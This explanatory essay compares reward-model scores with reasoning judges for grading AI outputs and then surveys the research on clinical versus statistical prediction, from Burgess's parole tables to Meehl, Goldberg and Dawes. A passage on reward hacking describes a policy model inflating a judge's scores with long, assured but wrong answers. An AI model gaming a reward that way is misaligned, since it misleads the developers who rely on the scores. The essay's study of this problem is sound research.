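# When reasoned verdicts beat simple scores for judging AI outputs

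## Two ways to judge an AI's answer: a score or a reasoned verdict

In research on language models, a judge is a model that evaluates another model's answer. In testing, developers use judges to grade models' answers to a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, because human graders are slow and expensive. In training, the judge's grade steers what a model learns to write. Some judges return only a number, while others write an analysis of the answer before giving a verdict.

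A program can check some answers without a judge, by running code against tests or comparing the result of a calculation with the known one. But suppose a user asks why Mars looks red. Answer A gives iron oxide, or rust, as the cause, and answer B gives copper oxide. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present such a pair of answers to two judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. A is right, but a simple program would struggle to establish that because the correct explanation can be worded in many ways. Users also want an answer that is clear and concise, and no answer key covers that. Stories and advice have no answer key at all. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call such domains non-verifiable in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Developers still depend on a judge to supervise training in these domains.

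### From a grade to a reward

Training with a judge runs in a loop, often for thousands of rounds. In each round, the model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a stock of prompts, and the judge scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces the update to the direction in which the weights must move to make an answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. A negative number moves the weights in the opposite direction.

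In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm, that number measures an answer against the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the answer's score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four answers about Mars, and the judge gives 2.0 to each of the two that name iron oxide and 1.0 to each of the two that name copper oxide. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each iron-oxide answer counts as +1 and each copper-oxide answer as −1.

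The policy receives only these numbers. If a judge writes a page of reasoning and then gives a 2.0, the policy receives the same signal as from a judge that gave only the 2.0. In this kind of training, written reasoning can therefore help only by making the number more accurate.

### How a scalar reward model works

The most common type of reward model, a scalar reward model, returns a single number for an answer and writes no text. Many papers call it a discriminative reward model. Developers build it from an ordinary language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. This list, called the hidden state, depends on that token and everything before it. A language model normally uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token. Developers replace that step with a linear layer, which multiplies each number in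 the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as r = hW, where r is the score, h is the hidden state of the last token and W is a column of weights. The linear layer uses the last token because only its hidden state depends on the whole question and the whole answer.

The weights come from people's choices. Raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and nobody ever writes down "2.0". To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of an answer is the exponential of its score s, then

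P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the iron-oxide answer scores 2.0 and the copper-oxide answer scores 1.0, their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by the sum of the two strengths gives 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a rater prefers the iron-oxide answer.

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

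loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose iron oxide and 1.31 if the rater chose copper oxide. Each training step adjusts the weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The adjustment is large when the model scored the rejected answer much higher, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A score of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only relative to another score, and can't be read as a mark out of ten or a probability. The model learns from pairs of answers, but in use it scores one answer at a time. Judging one answer alone is called pointwise judging, and choosing the better of two is called pairwise judging.

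### Judges that answer in words, and one that cannot

A direct judge keeps the language model's ordinary output and gives its verdict immediately. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) describe a pairwise version in *GRAM*. The model reads an instruction, the question and both answers, then produces one token, "A" or "B". Training raises the probability of the correct letter. To score a single new answer, they pair it with a reference answer that the model has generated, and use the probability that the new answer is better as its reward. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so they run the comparison in both orders and average the results. If the iron-oxide answer gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, its reward is 0.8.

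Mathematically, this is closely related to the scalar reward model. With two permitted letters, the probability of "A" again depends only on the difference between two internal numbers, and Wang and colleagues show that their training loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss plus a correction term. The practical difference is that a direct judge of this kind reads both explanations of the Martian colour together, whereas a scalar reward model scores each without seeing the other.

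A reasoning judge reads the same material but writes an analysis before the verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It instructs the model to compare the two answers and give a short explanation, ignoring the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The model must then finish with A, B or a tie in a fixed format that a program can read. On the Mars pair, the reasoning judge that Zhang and colleagues tested assessed each answer in turn, identified the copper oxide as a mistake, treated accuracy as the deciding criterion, and chose A.

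The analysis can change the verdict because a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. If a judge has just written that rust is red and that copper oxide is the wrong compound, those sentences become part of the input for its verdict. For the same reason, if the judge accepts the wrong oxide in its analysis, its verdict will probably be wrong too.

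Prompting is the easier way to get a reasoning judge, but one can also be trained. Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3, a family of open models. They first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the written reasoning and scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer a judge's score came to the larger model's. Their non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Both kinds were mainly pointwise, scoring each answer on its own with an integer from 0 to 9. Whole numbers make a coarse reward, so they used the expected score, which averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. For example, a judge that gives an 8 a probability of 70% and a 7 a probability of 30% yields 7.7.

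Pairwise verdicts take more work to turn into rewards, because the learning algorithm needs one number per answer. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues compare the policy's answers in pairs and count each answer's wins. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 comparisons, and a reasoning judge writes a new analysis for each. Liu and colleagues worked mostly with pointwise scores to avoid this kind of extra computation. A language model whose written verdict serves as a training reward is called a generative reward model, whether or not it reasons.

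Decision models are a newer type. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, define them as classifiers that return probabilities over a fixed list of permitted answers and write no free text. They tested Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and Decider, an open model that Perplexity built by further training a Qwen language model. Both models accept three forms of question. For a yes-or-no question, the model returns the probability of "yes", which the researchers count as a yes above 0.5. For a list of options, it returns a probability for each, and the most probable option is the answer. For an ordered scale, it returns an expected level, which the researchers round to the nearest level.

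A decision model can take a whole rubric, a list of separate criteria, in one request. For the Mars question, the criteria might be "names the correct compound" and "answers in under fifty words", and the model would return a probability for each. Each probability has a meaning on its own, unlike a scalar reward model's score of 2.0, and the question is written in ordinary language. A decision model differs less from a direct judge, which stops after a letter but could write more, as a decision model cannot.

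### Switching reasoning on and off

Some language models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Size and architecture are the same in both modes, so any difference in accuracy should come from the reasoning.

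Comparing a language model's judgments with reasoning on and off shows what written thinking adds, but this is a different test from comparing a reasoning judge with a scalar reward model. Researchers often conflate the two. A scalar reward model has a different output layer and has learned its scores from a large set of human preferences, whereas the Qwen3 judges in Zhang and colleagues' comparison worked from a prompt. A judge could easily do better with reasoning on than off and still do worse than a scalar reward model. To compare the two kinds of judge fairly, researchers have to train both from the same starting model on the same preferences, as Wang and colleagues did in *RRC* with a small Llama model.

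Turning reasoning "off" also means different things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues still asked the non-reasoning mode for a short explanation before the verdict, so their experiment compares a brief analysis with a long one. Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges wrote only the score, which makes them direct judges in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues also noticed that their smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, often skipped the thinking even when reasoning mode was on.

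### What makes one judge better than another

The obvious standard is accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues define as the share of examples on which the judge's preference matches the correct label. For the Mars pair the label is A, so a judge is either right or wrong. Elsewhere the label is an average of human opinions and can be unreliable. In one set of learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 46.8% of the averaged human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the correct answer depended on the rounding rule. Other experiments replace human labels with the judgments of a stronger model, called a gold judge. Accuracy then means agreement with the gold judge, even where it is wrong.

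A consistent judge gives the same verdict when it is shown the same material again, even if the two answers have swapped places. A scalar reward model with fixed weights does the same arithmetic each time. A reasoning judge usually picks its words partly at random, so a second analysis of the Mars answers may follow different reasoning and reach a different verdict. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, a language-model judge, agreed on 71 of 82 verdicts. The Decider gave identical verdicts and probabilities in two runs minutes apart. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which cannot happen with single scores. A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer.

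A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives an 80% probability are correct. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs of answers in which a judge stated the probability that the first answer was better. When the judge stated 80% or more, its average was 88%, but the first answer was better only 76% of the time. Such overconfidence is common in language-model judges, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). If the probabilities were trustworthy, a developer could accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send only the doubtful cases to an expensive judge or a person.

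One way to measure this is to sort verdicts into bands by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and success rate across the bands. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses this measure, called the expected calibration error, among others. Another measure is the Brier score, which Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, writes as (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over many cases, and lower is better. If a judge gives 0.8 to the iron-oxide answer and that answer is the better one, the score is 0.2², or 0.04. If it is not, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. A judge that states 0.8 every time and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16. If it is right only 60% of the time, it averages 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. Stating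 the true rate gives the lowest average, so a judge gains nothing by overstating its confidence. The Brier score also improves when a judge can tell good answers from bad, which calibration alone does not measure. On evenly balanced pairs, a judge that always says 0.5 is calibrated but does not help anyone choose between the answers.

The last standard matters only when a policy trains against the judge. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge's score as a proxy for what developers want. It cites a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking begins when raising the proxy score makes true performance fall. For example, a judge might slightly favour long, assured answers. This bias does little harm on ordinary answers, because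 careful writers often give more detail. But training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policy may end up writing long, assured paragraphs about copper oxide. It also produces odd answers unlike those in the judge's own training data, and the judge's scores are least reliable on such answers. Researchers detect the problem by having a gold judge score the same answers, and Liu and colleagues found that policies' scores rose with the training judge while falling with the gold judge. High accuracy on a fixed test set cannot rule out reward hacking, because the test answers did not come from a policy whose training rewarded exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

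### An older form of the same question

When does written reasoning make a judge more accurate, more consistent, better calibrated or harder to exploit, and when does a simple score do as well or better? Social scientists have asked a similar question about people since the 1920s. They compare clinical prediction, in which a person combines the information about a case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed, reproducible rule combines it. In Recht's restatement, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked in 1954 which is more accurate when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes. The rules have usually been at least as accurate as the people. Meehl's conditions fit pairwise judging fairly well, since there are two permitted verdicts and every judge can read the same text. The fit is looser in other respects, because a reasoning judge is itself a product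 of statistical training, and it evaluates an existing answer instead of predicting what a patient or a parolee will do. Still, people who deliberated over a case felt that they saw more than the rule could, yet their predictions were no better on average, which is reason enough to test a judge's written analysis before trusting it.

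## Clinicians against formulas: the parole studies and the meta-analyses

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) dates the earliest known comparison of expert judgment with a formula to 1928. It concerned parole, the supervised release of a prisoner before the sentence ends. In 1926 Illinois police had discovered that prison officials were selling paroles for cash and political favours, and the governor appointed a commission to examine the system (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*). For the commission's report, one of its members, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, tried to predict from prison records which men would violate their parole.

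### Burgess's 21 points

Burgess used the files of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, to classify each man on 21 factors, including offence, criminal record, age, work record and punishments in prison. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) explains the scoring with the work records from Joliet prison. Overall, 28.4% of Joliet parolees violated parole. The rate was 44.4% among men who had never worked, 30.3% among casual workers, 24.3% among irregular workers and 12.2% among regular workers. A man earned one point if his category had a lower violation rate than the prison as a whole, so regular and irregular workers scored 1 and the others scored 0. Burgess did the same for the other 20 factors and added up the points, giving every factor equal weight.

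For the 1,000 Joliet men, the totals sorted good risks from bad:

| Points | Men who kept parole | Men who violated it | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 6 | 19 | 76% |
| 5–6 | 28 | 57 | 67% |
| 7–9 | 161 | 126 | 44% |
| 10 | 58 | 30 | 34% |
| 11 | 85 | 25 | 23% |
| 12 | 90 | 16 | 15% |
| 13 | 83 | 8 | 9% |
| 14–15 | 137 | 3 | 2% |
| 16–21 | 67 | 1 | 1% |

Two prison psychiatrists had also predicted which men were likely to violate parole, which were unlikely to, and which were doubtful. Comparing their predictions with the points requires a cut-off above which the points count as a prediction of success. Recht uses a cut-off of ten points. Paul Meehl gives different figures for the formula in extracts that Pollock reprints in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Burgess's table yields Meehl's figures with a cut-off of seven.

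| Who predicted | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Formula, cut-off at 10 points | 86% | 51% |
| Formula, cut-off at 7 points | 76% | 69% |

With the cut-off at ten, the formula equals or beats both psychiatrists in both columns, though in places by only a point. With the cut-off at seven, it is worse at predicting success and much better at predicting violation. Psychiatrist A's predictions of violation were hardly better than chance, since 28.4% of all Joliet parolees violated parole.

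The comparison was unfair to both sides. The psychiatrists could leave hard cases as "doubtful", and nobody knows how many they left, while the formula had to classify everyone. Burgess, however, tested the formula on the same men whose outcomes had determined the points. Grove and Meehl think this gave the formula a negligible advantage, because the sample was large and Burgess did not fit any weights. But they also write that expert opinion decided which factors were favourable, whereas in Vold's account the violation rates decided it. The formula therefore used information about the outcomes, which the psychiatrists had not seen.

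The formula did not predict parole especially well either. A forecast of success for all 1,000 Joliet men would have been correct for 715 of them. The formula is correct for 722 with the cut-off at ten and 757 with the cut-off at seven. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reports a similar calculation for 22 published parole tables, which on average made only 16% fewer errors than a blanket forecast. Illinois nevertheless introduced the method in its prisons in 1933. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) remarks that the statistics nearly always agreed with common sense: married men, regular workers and men without a criminal record were the better risks.

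### Meehl's question

Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) collected the existing comparisons of clinicians with statistical rules. He required that a comparison involve only a few possible outcomes, give both sides the same data, and measure accuracy by the success rate over many cases, however convincing any single prediction was.

The second condition separates the kind of data from the way of combining it. A rule may use a psychiatrist's impressions if someone has recorded them in a form it can process. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, Wittman used such a rule to predict outcomes for 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to have electroshock therapy. The rule added up 30 ratings from each patient's history and examination, some as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. It predicted the correct one of five outcome categories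 for about 81% of patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. Experts can supply the inputs even where a formula combines them better.

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more so. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics had been inflated. Meehl was more cautious in 1954 than his reputation suggests. He noted that nearly all the studies predicted one of three things: success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some authors had said little about how skilled their clinicians were, and others had tested an equation on the same people they had used to fit it. Only five studies reported each clinician's results separately, so he could not tell whether the best clinicians were consistently good or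 just lucky.

### The meta-analyses

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest review. It is a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale to summarise them together. Grove and Meehl had described its design and main result in 1996. The researchers looked for studies in English since the 1920s that reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction of human behaviour or health. "Mechanical" covered any procedure that gives exactly the same result each time, from a single cut-off to early artificial intelligence programs. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. They left out comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to predict, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done.

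The researchers counted each study once, using the median difference between its human and mechanical predictions, so that a study with dozens of comparisons would not outweigh the rest. They counted a difference of at least 0.1 on their common scale as a win. For hit rates near the middle of the range, that means about ten percentage points, for example 60% against 50%. (Recht gives the margin as five points, which is narrower than the original.) The formula won in 64 studies (47%), the two methods tied in 64 (47%), and the clinicians won in 8 (6%).

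The shares vary somewhat with how the same studies are analysed. In the published summary by Grove and colleagues, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, and formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Even with the lowest figure for formulas and the highest for clinicians, formulas did substantially better about twice as often.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) reviewed 56 years of research, covering statistical methods but not other mechanical rules. By Recht's account, 52% of its 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% showed similar accuracy and 10% favoured the clinicians. The two reviews agree closely, but they are not independent because the literatures they cover overlap.

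In both reviews, formulas won only about half the time, but clinicians almost never won clearly, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The most common summary of this research, that formulas beat experts, leaves out those ties. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should still count for the formula because it is generally cheaper, but someone who cares only about accuracy could use either method in those cases.

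Grove had hoped to find fields in which clinicians do better. The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formulas had no obvious feature in common, in subject or profession. He and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the extra information many of the clinicians had. This is plausible, but eight studies are too few to rule out a small area of real expertise. Clinicians with more training or experience did no better against the formulas than those with less.

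### What extra information did for the clinicians

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more data than the clinicians. If interviews and personal files contain useful signs that a formula misses, clinicians had a good chance to show it in these studies.

Some of the clearest examples come from predicting college grades. Sarbin studied 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk entered each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw the same two numbers along with further test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's life. They then interviewed each student. Among men, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with actual grades and the equation's had 0.45, where 0 means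 no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Among women, the correlations were practically equal, at 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation.

Melton ran a larger test with 14 counsellors and 543 students. The counsellors made their predictions right after interviews lasting 45 minutes to an hour, and eleven of them were less accurate than an equation that used two numbers. The other three were slightly more accurate, but the differences could easily be chance. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office read letters of recommendation and students' statements as well as test results and school ranks. Their predictions and an equation's all correlated with later grades in the 0.60s, and the equation ranked second of the four.

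So the extra material usually failed to help, and interviews may have done harm. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. But this finding compares different studies, which may also have differed in their patients or the difficulty of the task, so it does not prove that the same clinicians would have done better without the interview.

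### The broken leg

The best argument for the expert is that a formula can only use the facts it was built to use. Meehl himself gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A table of past Fridays gives a 90% chance that he will go this week, even if he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the chance to nearly zero. No designer can list every such event in advance, but a person who learns of one sees at once that it matters.

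Meehl accepted that clinicians can sometimes spot real exceptions, but he argued that they also see exceptions that are not there, and that the only way to tell how often is to count. When a clinician says that a case is different, someone should record the prediction and later check how often such predictions come true. If the clinician still does worse than the table on those cases, it is sensible to ignore the objection. This is why the book ends by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word."

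When there are only two possible outcomes, overruling a formula means reversing its prediction, so it improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases where they do it. Overrides based on a fact as decisive as a broken leg easily meet that standard, but those based on a feeling that a prisoner seems sincere might not, however strong the feeling is.

Some early studies tested this kind of judgment. Melton let counsellors see the equation's prediction before making their own, and their predictions tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. Schuessler describes how, in 1934, a researcher named Laune asked several prisoners in Illinois to judge the parole prospects of 150 fellow inmates whom they knew personally. By 1950, others could compare these hunches with what 110 of the men had done on parole.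 The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's points, and neither was much better than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

These results show that people who know a case well can't be relied on to pick out the exceptions. The broken-leg argument could still be right, because rare and obvious exceptions may not have come up.

### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the formulas' success follows almost entirely from Meehl's conditions. His proof uses a standard argument from decision theory. Let y be 1 if a man violates parole and 0 if he does not, and let p be the forecast. A scoring rule S(p, y) gives each forecast a penalty, and the forecaster's result is the average penalty over all N men.

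The first step is to put men with identical data into the same group. Since a forecast may depend only on the data, every man in a group must get the same forecast. Call the data x, the number of men with that data n(x), and the share of them who violate parole q(x). The average penalty is then a weighted sum over the groups:

average penalty = Σ (n(x) / N) × [ q(x) · S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) · S(p(x), 0) ]

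The bracket is the average penalty within one group. A share q(x) of its members violate parole, and the forecast's penalty is S(p(x), 1) for each of them and S(p(x), 0) for each of the rest. Each group's forecast appears only in its own bracket, so the forecaster can choose the best one for each group separately. Apart from the scoring rule and the forecast, the bracket contains only q(x), so the best forecast depends on the group's violation rate and on nothing else about the men in it.

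With the Brier score, where the penalty is (p − y)², the bracket becomes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is the group's own rate. In Burgess's table, for example, 30 of the 88 men with ten points violated parole, so the best forecast for that group is 34%. Of the 25 men with two to four points, 19 violated parole, so the best forecast is 76%.

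| Forecast given to every man in the group | Average penalty, 10 points | Average penalty, 2–4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.341 | 0.760 |
| 0.34 | **0.225** | 0.359 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.76 | 0.400 | **0.182** |
| 1.00 | 0.659 | 0.240 |

An expert might treat the 25 high-risk men as individuals, giving 0.66 to some and 0.86 to others. If the violation rate is 76% in both groups, the expert's average penalty rises from 0.182 to 0.192. Distinctions between cases improve the score only if they match real differences in outcome.

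Other scoring rules lead to other forecasts, but these also depend only on the rate. If the score is the number of correct yes-or-no predictions, the best forecast for each group is its more common outcome. In Burgess's table, the two groups below seven points were the only ones in which most men violated parole, so a cut-off at seven predicts more men correctly than a cut-off at ten.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree on how to score predictions, they have also settled which prediction is best. The argument still holds if Professor Glotz breaks his leg, because Meehl's conditions require the rule to have the same information as the clinician. Once someone records the broken leg, Glotz belongs to the group of people with broken legs, who almost never go to the cinema.

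The proof is weaker than "almost by definition" suggests. It uses the true rates, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in, so a real formula has to estimate them from earlier cases. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million combinations, so with 1,000 men from a prison, most combinations would have no one in them. He instead added up the points and treated men with equal totals as alike, which is only an approximation. An experienced clinician might in principle estimate the rates better. The proof shows that the clinician and the formula are estimating the same quantity, but the evidence that formulas usually get at least as close comes from the 136 studies.

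### Where the argument stops

Recht also notes that the result applies only to multiple-choice questions with machine-readable data. Open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient, have no short list of outcomes whose rates someone could count. Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for those questions and never proposed to do away with them.

The result also depends on the future resembling the past. In 1938, Illinois drew up a new parole table from 9,000 cases. Schuessler reports that when the researcher Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, their violation rates were about 13% lower on average than the table predicted. Rates had fallen at every level of the score. Ohlin found the same problem in a sample of 8,013 parolees. He devised a yearly correction based on how many men violated parole in their first year, which made the predicted rates reasonably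 accurate again. By contrast, some medical risk scores go unrevised for decades, although they become unreliable within years.

An expert's experience comes from earlier cases, as a formula's data does, so a changing population does not automatically favour the expert. Under Meehl's conditions, the formula must also receive any evidence that the rates are changing. In practice someone has to notice the change and update the formula, and Recht warns that people who routinely follow formulas may become complacent or lose the expertise to do this.

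Last, he objects to the scoring itself. Averaging makes cases interchangeable, but a patient or a prisoner cares about their own outcome. Doctors and judges may also weigh benefits that the scoring rule leaves out, and they get no credit for this in a comparison based on that rule.

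## Simple formulas that beat the experts they copy

Researchers built many of the formulas in Meehl's comparisons from past outcomes, such as which men had violated parole, but such records are often unavailable. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges callers' risk but only occasionally learns what became of them. Goldberg wanted to improve such judgments without collecting outcomes, by building a formula that copies the psychologist's own ratings and using it in the psychologist's place.

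### Copying 29 psychologists

Goldberg checked the method on 861 patients from seven psychiatric hospitals and clinics whose diagnoses were known. About half had been diagnosed with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and the rest with neurosis, an emotional disturbance without that loss. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to use these scores to rate every patient from least to most psychotic. He had picked this problem because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a simple sum would miss.

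For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that brought the sums as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then measured how strongly the ratings and the sums each correlated with the diagnoses.

| Correlation with the true diagnosis | Psychologists' ratings | Linear models of the ratings |
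|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of the 29 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of the 29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate of the 29 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 sets of ratings averaged into one | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 25 of the 29 cases, and in the other four it trailed by 0.01 at most. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients, 86% of the models were more accurate than their psychologists on the other half. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, 72% were still more accurate on the rest.

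But the gain was small. A linear model fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, so modelling an expert is a poor substitute for using data on outcomes. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings also helped more than modelling a typical psychologist, but all 29 had to rate every patient.

### The lens model equation

A linear model of a person's ratings leaves out their random variation, which improves its predictions. A tired psychologist might rate a profile 7 on Monday and 5 on Friday, and language-model judges vary in a similar way, but the linear model gives the profile the same number every time. The linear model also leaves out any real insight the person has into patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, which makes its predictions worse.

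The lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd developed in 1964 and Tucker rewrote the same year, shows how these effects combine:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

It uses two linear models with the same inputs, or cues. One predicts the judge's ratings and the other predicts the outcomes.

| Term | Meaning | Average in Goldberg's study |
|---|---|---|
| r, accuracy | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes | 0.28 |
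| G, matching | Correlation between the two linear models' predictions | 0.68 |
| R_e, environment predictability | Correlation between the outcomes and the linear model of the outcomes | 0.46 |
| R_s, judge consistency | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear model of those ratings | 0.77 |
| C, unmodelled knowledge | Correlation between the parts of the ratings and the outcomes that the linear models fail to predict | 0.08 |

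Suppose matching is 0.8, environment predictability is 0.7 and judge consistency (R_s) is 0.7. Suppose also that the judge has no unmodelled knowledge, so C is 0. The judge's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.39. If the judge applied the same weights with perfect consistency, R_s would be 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, even though the judge would know nothing new about the cases.

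A linear model of the judge is this perfectly consistent version. Its accuracy is always G × R_e, because √(1 − R_s²) is 0 when R_s is 1. To match the model in this example, the human judge would need a C of about 0.33. In Goldberg's study, the psychologists would have needed about 0.13, but they averaged 0.08. They had some valid insight into the patterns, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than that insight raised it.

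The equation also explains why the averaged ratings were slightly more accurate than the model fitted to them. Averaging 29 people's ratings cancels most of their random variation, and R_s rose to 0.89. The model therefore had little random variation left to remove, but it still discarded the group's unmodelled knowledge (C = 0.13).

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for R_s, because a judge who applied a complicated rule the same way every time would also have a low R_s. If the rule were valid, C would be high and the judge could beat the model. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that studies have consistently found no such benefit, and that only the part of people's judgment that a linear model can reproduce is related to the outcome. Goldberg's psychologists were a mild exception, with a positive average C in six of the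 seven groups of patients.

### Random weights and equal weights

In 1971, Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, proposed that formulas that copy experts can beat them because experts follow valid principles but apply them unevenly, and the formula extracts the principles. He withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong." He had never checked whether an expert's weights did better than arbitrary ones, as they should if the formula captured the expert's principles.

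He asked a research assistant to run the test. They first standardised the cues, rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test score of 700 could sensibly be added to a grade average of 3.5. They also reversed some cues so that a higher value always pointed to a higher outcome. The assistant then drew random positive weights 10,000 times for each dataset. They also tried giving every cue the same weight, much as Burgess had done with his 21 parole factors.

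Dawes and Corrigan published the results in 1974, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises them for five data sets. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, and those for judges, models of the judges and random weights are averages.

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
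|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 psychologists, 11 cues) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades (80 Illinois students, 10 cues) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades (41 Oregon students, 10 cues) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings of students (admissions committee, 3 cues) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
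| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses (laboratory subjects, 3 cues) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

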